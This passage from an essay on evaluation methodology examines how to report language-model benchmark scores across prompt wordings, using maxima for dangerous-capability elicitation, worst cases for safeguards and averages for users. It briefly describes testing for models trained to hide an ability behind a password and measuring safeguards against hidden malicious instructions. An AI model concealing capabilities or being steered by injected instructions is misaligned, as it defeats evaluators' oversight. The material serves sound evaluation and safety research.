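$$\max_{m \in E} S(m) \le \max_{m \in A} S(m)$$

The best score found is a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve, and further searching can only raise it. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound and says further training, longer runs or different prompts could reveal more capability.

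An evaluator therefore needs only one method that gets a model across the threshold to show that the model has the capability. If no method does, the evaluator has shown only that these methods were not enough.

The inequality applies to long-run scores, but luck can inflate a measured maximum unless the final score comes from held-out items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for this, and calls failing to keep the held-out items separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Familiar test material can also inflate a score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI suspected that familiarity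 had inflated the score, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

A lower bound on dangerous capability doesn't show that the model is safe unless the evaluator also adds a safety margin or argues that the prompt search was good enough.

A margin means acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. Shah and colleagues describe developers who set a buffer, measured in months or in a form of training compute, and choose a test score that indicates the model is still that far from the threshold. The EU code uses a margin when comparing models. Signatories can treat a new model as no riskier than an older, accepted one if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher, but they must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. This comparison only works if the evaluators tried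 equally hard with both models.

An ordinary safety margin can't make up for a careless search for a model's best performance. Shah and colleagues cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance by up to 20 times. A developer who had tested the model without these techniques and doubled its score to be safe would still have greatly underestimated its capability.

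Evaluators can test whether a search was adequate. They can ask a second team to beat the result. They can also train a copy of a model to hide an ability unless it sees a password, then check whether their methods uncover the ability without the password. Finally, they can plot the score against the amount of computation allowed. If the curve is still rising where the budget ends, the true maximum is probably higher. None of these tests rules out a technique that nobody has thought of, but evaluators can at least say they know of no easy way to improve the score by much.

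Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short, but questions the budget for one of the automated tests, which involved designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public price of a related model. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommend that Anthropic raise the allowance, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current limit. Showing how the score changes would be the most useful, since readers could then see whether the limit made any difference.

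Full elicitation is expensive, and not every model needs it. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easy tests and weak elicitation if the developer is running the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This seems right for a small model that fails even the simplest tasks, but the developer has to notice in time that a model is nearing the threshold, and weak elicitation makes that harder.

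### Whether the attacker can recognise a success

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often let a model attempt the same task several times. Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it is an item-level best taken over repeated attempts instead of prompt variants. In a comparison of eight developers' leading models from 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported pass@5 for long written answers in virology, OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity. The other five, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, did not mention any elicitation methods. They may have used some without reporting them, but outsiders cannot tell how hard they tried to elicit dangerous capabilities.

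The number of attempts makes a large difference. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%.

For hacking, the best result is usually the relevant one, because an attacker can tell whether an attempt has given access to the target computer. If four attempts fail and the fifth works, the attacker can use the fifth. ExploitBench similarly gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes full control of the program. Otherwise, the score is the share of 16 intermediate steps that the model achieved in at least one attempt. If one attempt achieves four steps and another achieves two different ones, the score is 6/16, although no single attempt achieved six steps. This scoring rule is appropriate if an attacker can combine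 partial successes from different attempts, but it overstates the model's capability if not.

The chance that at least one answer is right overstates the danger when an amateur asks for help with a laboratory procedure. Five attempts may produce five different procedures, one of them correct, and the amateur may be unable to tell which. Trying each one takes time and materials.

The right statistic then depends on what the attacker knows about prompts. An attacker who has tested several prompts on similar questions with known answers can use the best one throughout and score about the template-level maximum. An attacker without this information is in effect picking a prompt at random and can expect the mean. In the earlier table of four prompts and five items, both attackers get 60%, while one who recognises correct answers gets the item-level best of 80%. Most real attackers probably fall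 between these scores, since they can rule out some obviously wrong answers without knowing the right one.

Multiple-choice tests are a poor fit for pass@*k*. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, but an attacker who can't tell which guess is correct gains nothing from the guesses. Long written answers are much harder to get right by luck.

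Developers can also monitor for suspicious requests and restrict users who make too many, so an attacker using a company's service may get only a few tries before losing access. An attacker with a private copy of the weights has no such limit. An evaluator can therefore justify a small *k* for a monitored service, but not for a model that anyone can download.

### The reversal for safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, and the evaluator records whether the model withholds harmful help. In this test a high score is good for safety, so the attacker looks for the developer's lowest score. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when the safeguard holds against attempt *i* on harmful request *j*, the attacker succeeds when $1 - Y_{ij}$ is 1, and

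$$\max_i (1 - Y_{ij}) = 1 - \min_i Y_{ij}$$

The attacker's best result on each request is the developer's worst. A refusal is the result the developer hopes for in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it may hide an ability, so OpenAI counts it as a success when scoring the model's capability.

OpenAI uses the item-level worst in one test of Astra's refusals. In that test, an automated attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. But for malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, OpenAI reports an average over individual queries, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The improvement is large, but 99.79% can still be too low against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts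 are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

The bound also reverses, so the lowest score found is an upper bound on a safeguard's strength. One successful attack proves that there is a weakness, but even after a thousand failed attacks, a longer search might find one that works. Shah and colleagues compensate by giving their testers advantages an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with its protections loosened. If the testers still fail, an outsider probably will too. Shah and colleagues also recommend separating the testers from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't overlook the same weakness. Signatories of the EU code commit to testing their safeguards under adversarial pressure and to considering how likely those safeguards are to become less effective.

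Comparing models on a fixed set of attacks can mislead for the same reason that a shared prompt can. OpenAI's static set contains attacks that automated attackers designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models do worse on it than Astra. OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker it hadn't used in training Astra, which tests whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks, but these attacks were still aimed at the older models. A fair comparison of worst cases requires a new search against each model with the same budget.

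## Reporting the average across prompts

The average score across prompts suits most people who use a language model. Unlike someone tuning a product or attacking a safeguard, they type a question in whatever words come to mind and never find out how other wordings would have done. The average is the score they can expect before their wording is known.

### The expected score

The mean, AvgP, is the share of correct answers in the whole score table. If every prompt variant and every item is equally likely, it is also the chance that the model answers correctly. A user who expected Model A's maximum of 90% would get a lower score with four of its five prompts.

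Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, derive the same statistic from a theory of what a test score means. They start from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, and add a term for wording. The model's result on item *j* is

$$\phi_j = \theta_j + s(x_j) + \epsilon_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability on that question, $s(x_j)$ is the shift caused by the wording $x_j$, and $\epsilon_j$ is random error. With only one wording per question, nobody can separate the ability from the shift. Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the shifts average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, so that averaging over wordings recovers the ability. Adding more items doesn't do this reliably. The same people usually write a whole benchmark in the same style, so the shifts may all push the score in one direction.

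The zero-average assumption nearly defines ability as average performance. A safety evaluator could instead say that a model has an ability if any wording of the prompt elicits it.

The mean also uses all the data. In a test with 40 prompts and 100 items, it averages over 4,000 answers, while the maximum is the accuracy on one prompt's 100 answers. Changing one prompt's score moves the mean by at most 2.5 percentage points, so a single lucky or unlucky wording has a limited effect.

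When the number of model calls is fixed, using some of them on extra wordings can reduce error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using the same number of calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. An evaluator with a single prompt gains nothing more once every question has been used. Using the remaining calls on other wordings cut the error to about half when the total number of calls was larger. Asking each question three times in the same words was worse, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design that added wordings.

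Mizrahi and colleagues think developers should report the average when they present a new model on a range of tasks, because they don't know how customers will phrase requests and the average limits the effect of unusually good or bad prompts. A single official prompt can also overstate a model's performance. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four early OpenAI models on LMentry, the benchmark's own instructions produced higher scores than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest model, the scores were 21 points higher on average.

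### Estimating the mean without filling the table

For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the mean as follows:

1. For each item, draw one prompt at random from the pool.
2. Run the model on every item with the prompt drawn for it, and compute the share of correct answers.
3. Repeat with new draws, 20 times in their study, and average the results.

With 100 items, this takes 2,000 answers, instead of the 17,500 needed to run all 175 or so paraphrases.

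The method works because the mean treats all cells of the table alike. Let $q_j$ be the share of prompts under which the model answers item *j* correctly. In any run, item *j* has a chance $q_j$ of being marked correct, so the expected score of the run is the average of the $q_j$, which is AvgP. Even a single run is therefore an unbiased estimate. If the draws are independent, the typical error of one run is

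$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{J} q_j(1-q_j)} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{J}}$$

For 100 items, this is at most 5 points, and for the average of 20 runs at most about 1.1.

Mixing prompts within a run makes the score depend less on any one prompt. If an evaluator picked one of Model A's five prompts at random and used it for every item, the score could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. With a new random draw for each of 100 items, the score would usually fall within 10 points of the true mean of 65%. *Instance-level Randomization* (2025) applies the same idea to every random factor that affects a score. Its method was about as robust as earlier ones and used less than half the compute.

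The estimator can't recover the maximum or the minimum, because each run mixes prompts. For Model A, the best of 20 runs on 100 items would typically score no more than about 74% and the worst no less than about 56%, while the best prompt scores 90% and the worst 40%. More items would widen this gap, and with 10,000, nearly all runs would fall within a point of 65%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore needed a separate staged search for the maximum.

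The 20 runs give some information about each item's worst-case score. An item that fails in any run has failed under at least one wording, but an item that passes all 20 could still fail under one of the 155 or more paraphrases that the runs didn't use.

### How many prompts are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, treat a model's score as a random variable. Let *S* be the set of all versions of a test that keep its meaning, and let $\varepsilon(s)$ be the model's score on version *s*. They want the mean and variance of that score:

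$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\varepsilon(s) \qquad \mu_2 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(\varepsilon(s) - \mu_1\big)^2$$

The set is far too large to run in full, so an evaluator has to estimate both from a random sample of versions. Lior and colleagues call a sample size reliable if the estimate has less than a 10% chance of missing the true value by more than 0.01, or one percentage point in the case of the mean. Their procedure for finding the size has four steps:

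1. Run one reference model on 100 random versions of the test, and treat the average as the truth.
2. Take subsets of *n* versions and record how far each subset's average falls from the average of all 100.
3. Find the smallest *n* for which 95% of these gaps are at most one point.
4. Run every model on that many random versions, and report the distribution of its scores.

They applied this to Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, with the Llama model as the reference. The tests were MMLU, GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). On the two multiple-choice tests, they varied the instruction, the order of the answers, their labels and the characters separating them. Running the reference model cost $420, and running each of the others cost $60 to $100.

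All five models' scores varied from version to version on all three tests, and their ranges often overlapped too much to show a clear winner. The number of versions needed also varied with the model and the test, so Lior and colleagues recommend estimating it for each dataset. By the standard formula for the error of an average, if a model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across versions, about 15 versions are enough to get within one point of the true average 95% of the time, while a standard deviation of 5 points requires about 96.

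A small model may be able to replace a large one in the first step. Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper estimate of the number needed for the 70B model on all three tests. This is only one pair of models, from the same family, so it is weak evidence for using one company's small model to plan a test of another company's model.

The procedure can also underestimate the number of versions needed. The subsets come from the same 100 runs used as the true values, so the gap falls to zero at 100 however much the model's scores vary. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the procedure would stop at about 50 versions instead of 96. A tolerance of 0.01 is strict for the mean but much too loose for the variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of 0.0025, so an evaluator could report a variance of zero and still be within the tolerance.

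### What paraphrasing costs on average

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues compared accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy over all wordings. The table shows some of their results on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, average | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, average |
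|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning | 95.4% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 80.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B lost an average of 4.9 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH-500, which is small compared with its worst-case results on other tests. Long reasoning raised Qwen-3 32B's scores but reduced its average loss on GSM8K only from 5.4 points to 4.9. The average loss was even smaller on TruthfulQA, where 5 of the 13 models in the main comparison scored slightly higher on average than with the original wording.

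Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the loss on GSM8K. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check that meaning was preserved on about one GSM8K pair in 13. If most of those paraphrases changed the problem, they could account for much of a five-point drop. GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation. Its average fell by 4.3 points, but its score fell by only 0.4 points when Faghih and colleagues scored each question by the model's most common result across all wordings. A few bad paraphrases scattered over many questions would have this effect, but so would a real weakness on unusual wordings.

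If the average is usually within a few points of the ordinary score, running the test many times may not be worthwhile, but the difference is sometimes large. Faghih and colleagues consider accuracy on the original wording a sound proxy for comparing models' overall performance, and in Messing's MMLU test, four prompts gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. For davinci, however, the difference was 21 points. For the embedding models that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested, the standard deviation across prompts was typically 2–6% of the mean score, but reached 30–45% for some combinations of BGE model and task. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation lies. If a few very different prompts give nearly the same score, the evaluator can spend the rest of the budget on more items.

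### Which prompts go into the mean

A mean describes a set of prompts, and somebody has to choose the set. The simple average also gives every prompt the same weight, although some wordings are much more common than others. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the general form is

$$\text{weighted mean} = \sum_{i=1}^{I} w_i S_i$$

and AvgP is the case in which every weight is 1/*I*. Lior and colleagues make this choice openly, treating all versions that keep the meaning as equally likely. Jo and Wilson say the true distribution of wordings is unknowable, so any way of generating prompts is a modelling decision.

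The choice of weights can determine which model scores higher. Model A averages 87.5% on its two best prompts and 50% on the other three, while Model B always scores between 69% and 75%. A has the higher expected score if more than two-thirds of users write prompts like its best two, and B does if fewer than half do. The earlier table weighted the five prompts equally, which set that share at 40% and gave B the higher mean, but the example provides no evidence that real users write prompts in those proportions.

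Every statistic computed across prompts depends on which prompts are included, and the maximum and minimum can each depend on a single prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing invalid paraphrases hardly changed how models ranked by average score. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen removed near-duplicates from their machine-written prompts so that one phrasing wouldn't count many times, and found that human-written prompts gave broadly similar scores.

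These checks show that some bad prompts can be included without changing the mean much. They provide less assurance when the set leaves out a whole style of writing, such as the short, misspelled requests that people type on their phones. A company with records of real requests could estimate the weights from them. Without such records, it should at least publish the prompts so that others can reweight the results.

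### Scores at two levels

Model A's mean score across five prompts is 65%, but it scores either at least 85% or at most 60% on each one. Mizrahi and colleagues found more extreme cases on LMentry's rhyming task, where two small open models, Falcon and Vicuna, both reached 74% with their best prompt but averaged 17% and 15% across prompts. If every prompt had given Falcon either 74% or 0%, fewer than a quarter would have given 74%. That is a simplification, but models built on LLaMA, which include Vicuna, did score under 5% on many LMentry paraphrases. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that the Qwen3 embedding model's scores on a search task had two peaks across prompts, with the published score at the smaller, higher-scoring peak.

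Defenders of the mean can reply that it predicts the total number of correct answers. If Model A receives a million requests worded in ways spread evenly over the five prompts, it will answer about 650,000 correctly, whether or not any individual user sees a 65% success rate. A user who words every question differently will see about that rate in the long run, because they are sampling prompts as the random-prompt estimator does.

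The reply fails for a product with one fixed template, because its accuracy will stay at one level or the other. Its developer needs to know which prompts work, and the mean doesn't show that. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) prefers the median because outliers don't affect it. Model A's median would be 60%, but that would also hide the two levels.

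### Erratic models and mediocre ones

A model that scored 65% under every prompt would have the same mean as Model A. Whether the two models should get the same score depends on how much harm their mistakes do. If each wrong answer does the same harm whoever receives it, the models do equal harm and deserve equal scores. But a tool may need a minimum accuracy to be useful. If that minimum is 80%, Model A is useful under two of its five prompts and the steady model under none. If it is 60%, the steady model is useful under all five, while Model A fails under two.

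It is doubtful that all wrong answers do equal harm when the same people always receive them. Faghih and colleagues point out that wording varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect. If one group of users tends to write prompts like Model A's worst, that group consistently gets 40% accuracy, however well the model does for other users.

Reporting the variance or standard deviation alongside the mean, as Lior and colleagues suggest, would distinguish the two models. Model A's standard deviation is about 19 points, Model B's is about 2, and the steady model's is zero. But a standard deviation doesn't show whether the unusual prompts score above or below the mean. A model that scores 55% on nine prompts and 5% on the tenth has the same mean (50%) and standard deviation (15 points) as one that scores 45% on nine prompts and 95% on the tenth.

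## Reporting the worst case across prompts

A high average score doesn't help people who usually word their prompts in a way the model performs badly on. The lowest score, often called the floor, is the one that matters to them.

Cao and colleagues base their argument for reporting the worst-case score on the situation of ordinary users. Most users will never become skilled at writing prompts or spend long trying, and someone with only one question has no known answers that a prompt optimiser could use.

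The worst-case score also fits what people usually mean by reliability. A company that calls its system reliable is telling each customer that it will work however they phrase the request, within reason. If one reasonable wording fails, that claim is false, even if the average score is high.

### RobustAlpacaEval

RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark by Cao and colleagues, tests chatbots on paraphrased requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers checked and revised them by hand, which made eleven prompts per request including the original. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's reply was better, so a score of 50% means the two were equally good. The worst and best scores are taken separately for each request.

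| | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.4% | 19.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.8% | 24.0% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% |

Llama 2 70B did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo with the best wording of each request, but its chance of winning fell below 10% with the worst. The 70B model's average was about 10 points higher than the 7B model's, but its worst score was only 4 points higher. These models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Part of the gap between the best and worst scores is noise, since the lowest of eleven imperfect grades would be below average even if wording made no difference.

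Cao and colleagues found no way to recognise bad wordings, which makes them hard for users to avoid and makes the worst-case score more important. The three Llama models shared the same worst paraphrase on only 2% of requests, and the seven tested models almost never all did. Neither the model's familiarity with a prompt's text nor its internal states predicted which paraphrase would do badly. Asking the model which of two paraphrases it would answer better worked about as well as chance. Even when the choice was between the best and the worst paraphrase, Llama 2 70B picked the better one only 59% of the time.

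A developer can raise the worst score by having the model combine its predictions under all the paraphrases as it writes. Every paraphrase then leads to the same reply, so the worst, average and best scores are equal. For Llama 2 70B, that single score was 31.4%, 22 points above its old worst score and 2 points above its old average. For the 13B model it was 17.3%, well above the old worst score but nearly 7 points below the old average. A developer would therefore adopt this method for the 13B model if judged on the worst score, but not if judged on the average. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each reply.

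Training for consistency has had less effect. In *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, Llama 3 8B still had a worst score of 3.1% and a best of 37.8% after training with one such method.

### BenchDrift

The Phi-4 scores quoted earlier, 38.2% at worst and 99.2% at best on GSM8K, come from BenchDrift, a procedure that Thakur and colleagues developed for questions with fixed answers. It uses four language models:

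1. A generator rewrites each problem. It may change the wording, the names, the tone and setting, or the way the problem is organised.
2. A validator discards any variant that no longer has the original answer.
3. The tested model answers the original and every remaining variant once, at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers.
4. A judge marks the answers, accepting "twelve" or "a dozen" for 12.

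Thakur and colleagues ran this on eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, with 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. They call the loss of an originally correct answer under at least one variant negative drift, and the recovery of an originally wrong one positive drift. As shares of all the problems, these give the worst and best scores described earlier:

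$$\text{Best} = \text{Reported} + \text{Positive drift} \qquad \text{Worst} = \text{Reported} - \text{Negative drift}$$

For Phi-4 on GSM8K, positive drift was 5.8% and negative drift was 55.2%. The next table shows the GSM8K results for all eight models. Its last column divides negative drift by the reported score, which gives the share of correct answers each model lost.

| | Worst | Reported | Best | Share of correct answers lost |
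|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.2% | 86.2% | 98.2% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.4% | 48.0% | 88.8% | 91% |
| Granite 34B Code | 1.4% | 48.0% | 88.6% | 97% |

Stronger models can lose more points because a model can only lose points on questions it had answered correctly. Phi-4 could lose up to 93.4 points and gain at most 6.6, while Mistral 7B could lose up to 48.4 and gain at most 51.6. Losses exceeded gains in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported score above 60%, and in half of those below 60%.

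The last column of the table casts doubt on Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Phi-4 lost 59% of its correct answers, while the weaker Mistral 7B lost 94%. Net loss did rise almost in a straight line with the reported score, but it would do so even if every model lost the same share of its right answers and recovered the same share of its wrong ones. Still, a model that scores high on one wording can have a much lower worst-case score.

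Some kinds of rewriting did far more damage than others. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when blank space was added. The ranking of kinds by damage was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' failure to predict bad wordings, because they compared individual paraphrases rather than broad kinds of rewriting. But the similarity could also come from faulty variants, since every model will fail a question that lacks the information needed to answer it. The four-books example, whose printed version omits the measurements, belongs to the most damaging kind.

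Thakur and colleagues repeated the study with different helper models to see whether the results depended on the original three. The order of the tested models from least to most fragile hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98, but average negative drift fell from 45.9% in the main study to between 34.0% and 36.2% in the three repeats. Thakur and colleagues describe this shift of up to 11.9 points as within the confidence intervals of their individual results, but none of those intervals extends more than 4.4 points either way. Replacing only the validator and the judge lowered the average by 9.7 points, whereas replacing only the generator changed it by 1.7 points. The study is therefore much better evidence of which models are more fragile than of how low their worst-case scores are.

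Qwen3 8B's results are a further reason for caution. Its reported score on GSM8K was 48.0%, but Faghih and colleagues measured 93.2% for the same model on the original wording. In one of BenchDrift's worked examples, it miscalculates the cost of four apples at $3 and two oranges at $5 when the sale takes place at a farmers' market. Failures on such easy sums may come from the set-up rather than the wording, for example if the program cut replies short.

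### Consistency in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests current models on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance of getting all four questions right on four tries each, 16 in all:

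$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of correct answers out of six on question *j*. A model that is always right on three of the questions and wrong once in six tries on the fourth gets 5/15, or a third, for the family.

| | One try | All 16 tries right | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
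| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. The best-case score is nearly the same for every model, so it doesn't help compare them. The worst-case score separates them clearly and also shows the effect of longer reasoning. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from its lowest to its highest tested reasoning effort increased its score on one try from 79.3% to 91.7%, and its score when all 16 tries had to be right from 35.3% to 67.6%.

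Rewording can explain only part of this inconsistency, because the test also requires a model to answer the same question correctly on repeated tries. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong with the wording unchanged. *PrefPO* (2026), a prompt-optimisation paper that also uses an all-or-nothing score, calculates that even an unchanged prompt with a 95% success rate passes 20 runs out of 20 only about 36% of the time.

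Unlike those in the other studies, these variants can have a different answer from the original question, for example because an object in the picture has changed colour. They keep the original's logic and difficulty, so they are closer to similar items than to prompt variants. Failing one question in a family was only weakly related to failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% it would have had if failures on the four questions were unrelated.

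Anyone scores lower when they have to answer all four questions in a family correctly. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the variants and their mistakes were independent, with one try at each question, they would get all four right only about 68% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that made at least one model fail during development. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after that work finished, which reduces the selection bias, but the questions are still harder for models than everyday requests. Most of the mistakes involved pictures. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families. The benchmark is good evidence that leading models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions, but it doesn't show how many of those mistakes come from rewording.

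### Floors for a fixed template

The worst-case scores so far are item-level. For a small business that writes one instruction and never tests it, the relevant worst case is the template-level minimum, which is usually much higher. *SCORE* (2025) tested models on MMLU-Pro with ten prompts. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 72.8% and got 69.5% with its worst prompt. The drop was larger for Mistral Large, from 63.6% to 49.9%, and for Llama 3.1 8B, from 44.4% to 33.3%.

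The two floors differ because few templates are bad for every question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the combination of a particular template with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in four models' results, and for over 70% on two language-understanding tasks. Sadrieh therefore prefers to measure how much results vary on each example, rather than the score of the worst template. The template-level minimum is still the right floor for the business's total number of correct answers, but it is little help in judging whether a given customer would have got a different answer by asking differently.

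A floor can also serve as a pass-or-fail test for a model. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) asked whether small models can take over minor jobs inside an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. The four jobs were approving computer commands, finding relevant memories, deciding what to remember and choosing a tool. For each job, they set a threshold τ based on simple methods that don't use a language model, such as keyword search.

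A model passes only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the threshold. (For an error rate, such as the share of dangerous commands approved, the upper end has to be below a limit.) The worst-case version of the rule demands this under every wording:

$$\min_i L_i \ge \tau$$

where $L_i$ is the lower confidence bound on the score with prompt *i*. Hu and Ramachandran tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on the four jobs, with the original prompt and three paraphrases. None of the 112 combinations passed.

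Three of them did reach the threshold if one ignores the margin of error. Llama 3.2 1B chose the right tool 91.3% of the time under one wording, exactly the threshold, but only 55.1% of the time under another. A developer who had tried just the first prompt and looked only at the score would have approved the model. In the command test, Qwen3 0.6B approved only 1.2% of dangerous commands with the original prompt, but it was refusing nearly everything and approved only 2.9% of safe commands. With two of the paraphrases, it approved everything, including all the dangerous commands.

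The study shows how such a rule would work, but not how often paraphrases would change the result, because every model had already failed with the original prompt. The rule is also strict, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low, for the same reason that the highest is too high, and using the lower confidence bound reduces it further. With few test items, a good model could fail by chance. That risk is acceptable if a cheap method already works, but less so if there is no other tool.

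### Whether accuracy already predicts the floor

There would be no need to measure the worst-case score if an ordinary score predicted it well. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that it largely does. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 set-ups that varied the wording, the worked examples and the temperature, or added noise such as random text. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer in all 24 set-ups.

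Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, every model was right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer in all 24 set-ups on 81% to 94% of the reviews. That share would have been 33% to 54% if mistakes had fallen at random across the set-ups. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that very high performance on a task is a good sign of consistency, and that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring robustness separately.

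This fits the BenchDrift results, in which the stronger models kept a larger share of their correct answers, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave out worst-case scores. Even on IMDB, the models changed their answer at least once on 6% to 19% of the reviews, which is a lot for a task they had supposedly mastered. Models with nearly equal scores can also differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's two open models scored within a point of each other, but the larger gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller to only 56%. Anyone choosing between them for a job that requires consistency would need to know about this difference.

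### Strict graders

A low score under some wording may be caused by the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 templates per benchmark and scored the results in two ways. On the multiple-choice tests, the older method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, without using its written reply. These probabilities can shift when the template labels the options differently. The newer method uses a language model to judge whether the reply matches the correct answer.

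On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's score ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with the older scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, it averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of about half a point, so even the worst template must have scored at least 88%. The earlier low of 25%, about what guessing would achieve, was therefore almost entirely due to the scoring method. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable scores, so the better grader doesn't have to be a language model.

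Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence supports this for template-level scores but not for item-level ones. They had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. The model got 27% of the questions right under some templates and wrong under others, so the item-level best and worst scores were 27 points apart even with human marking. The gap was 48 points on GPQA-Diamond and 12 on SimpleQA. As in the earlier table of four prompts and five items, gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

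### Faulty variants

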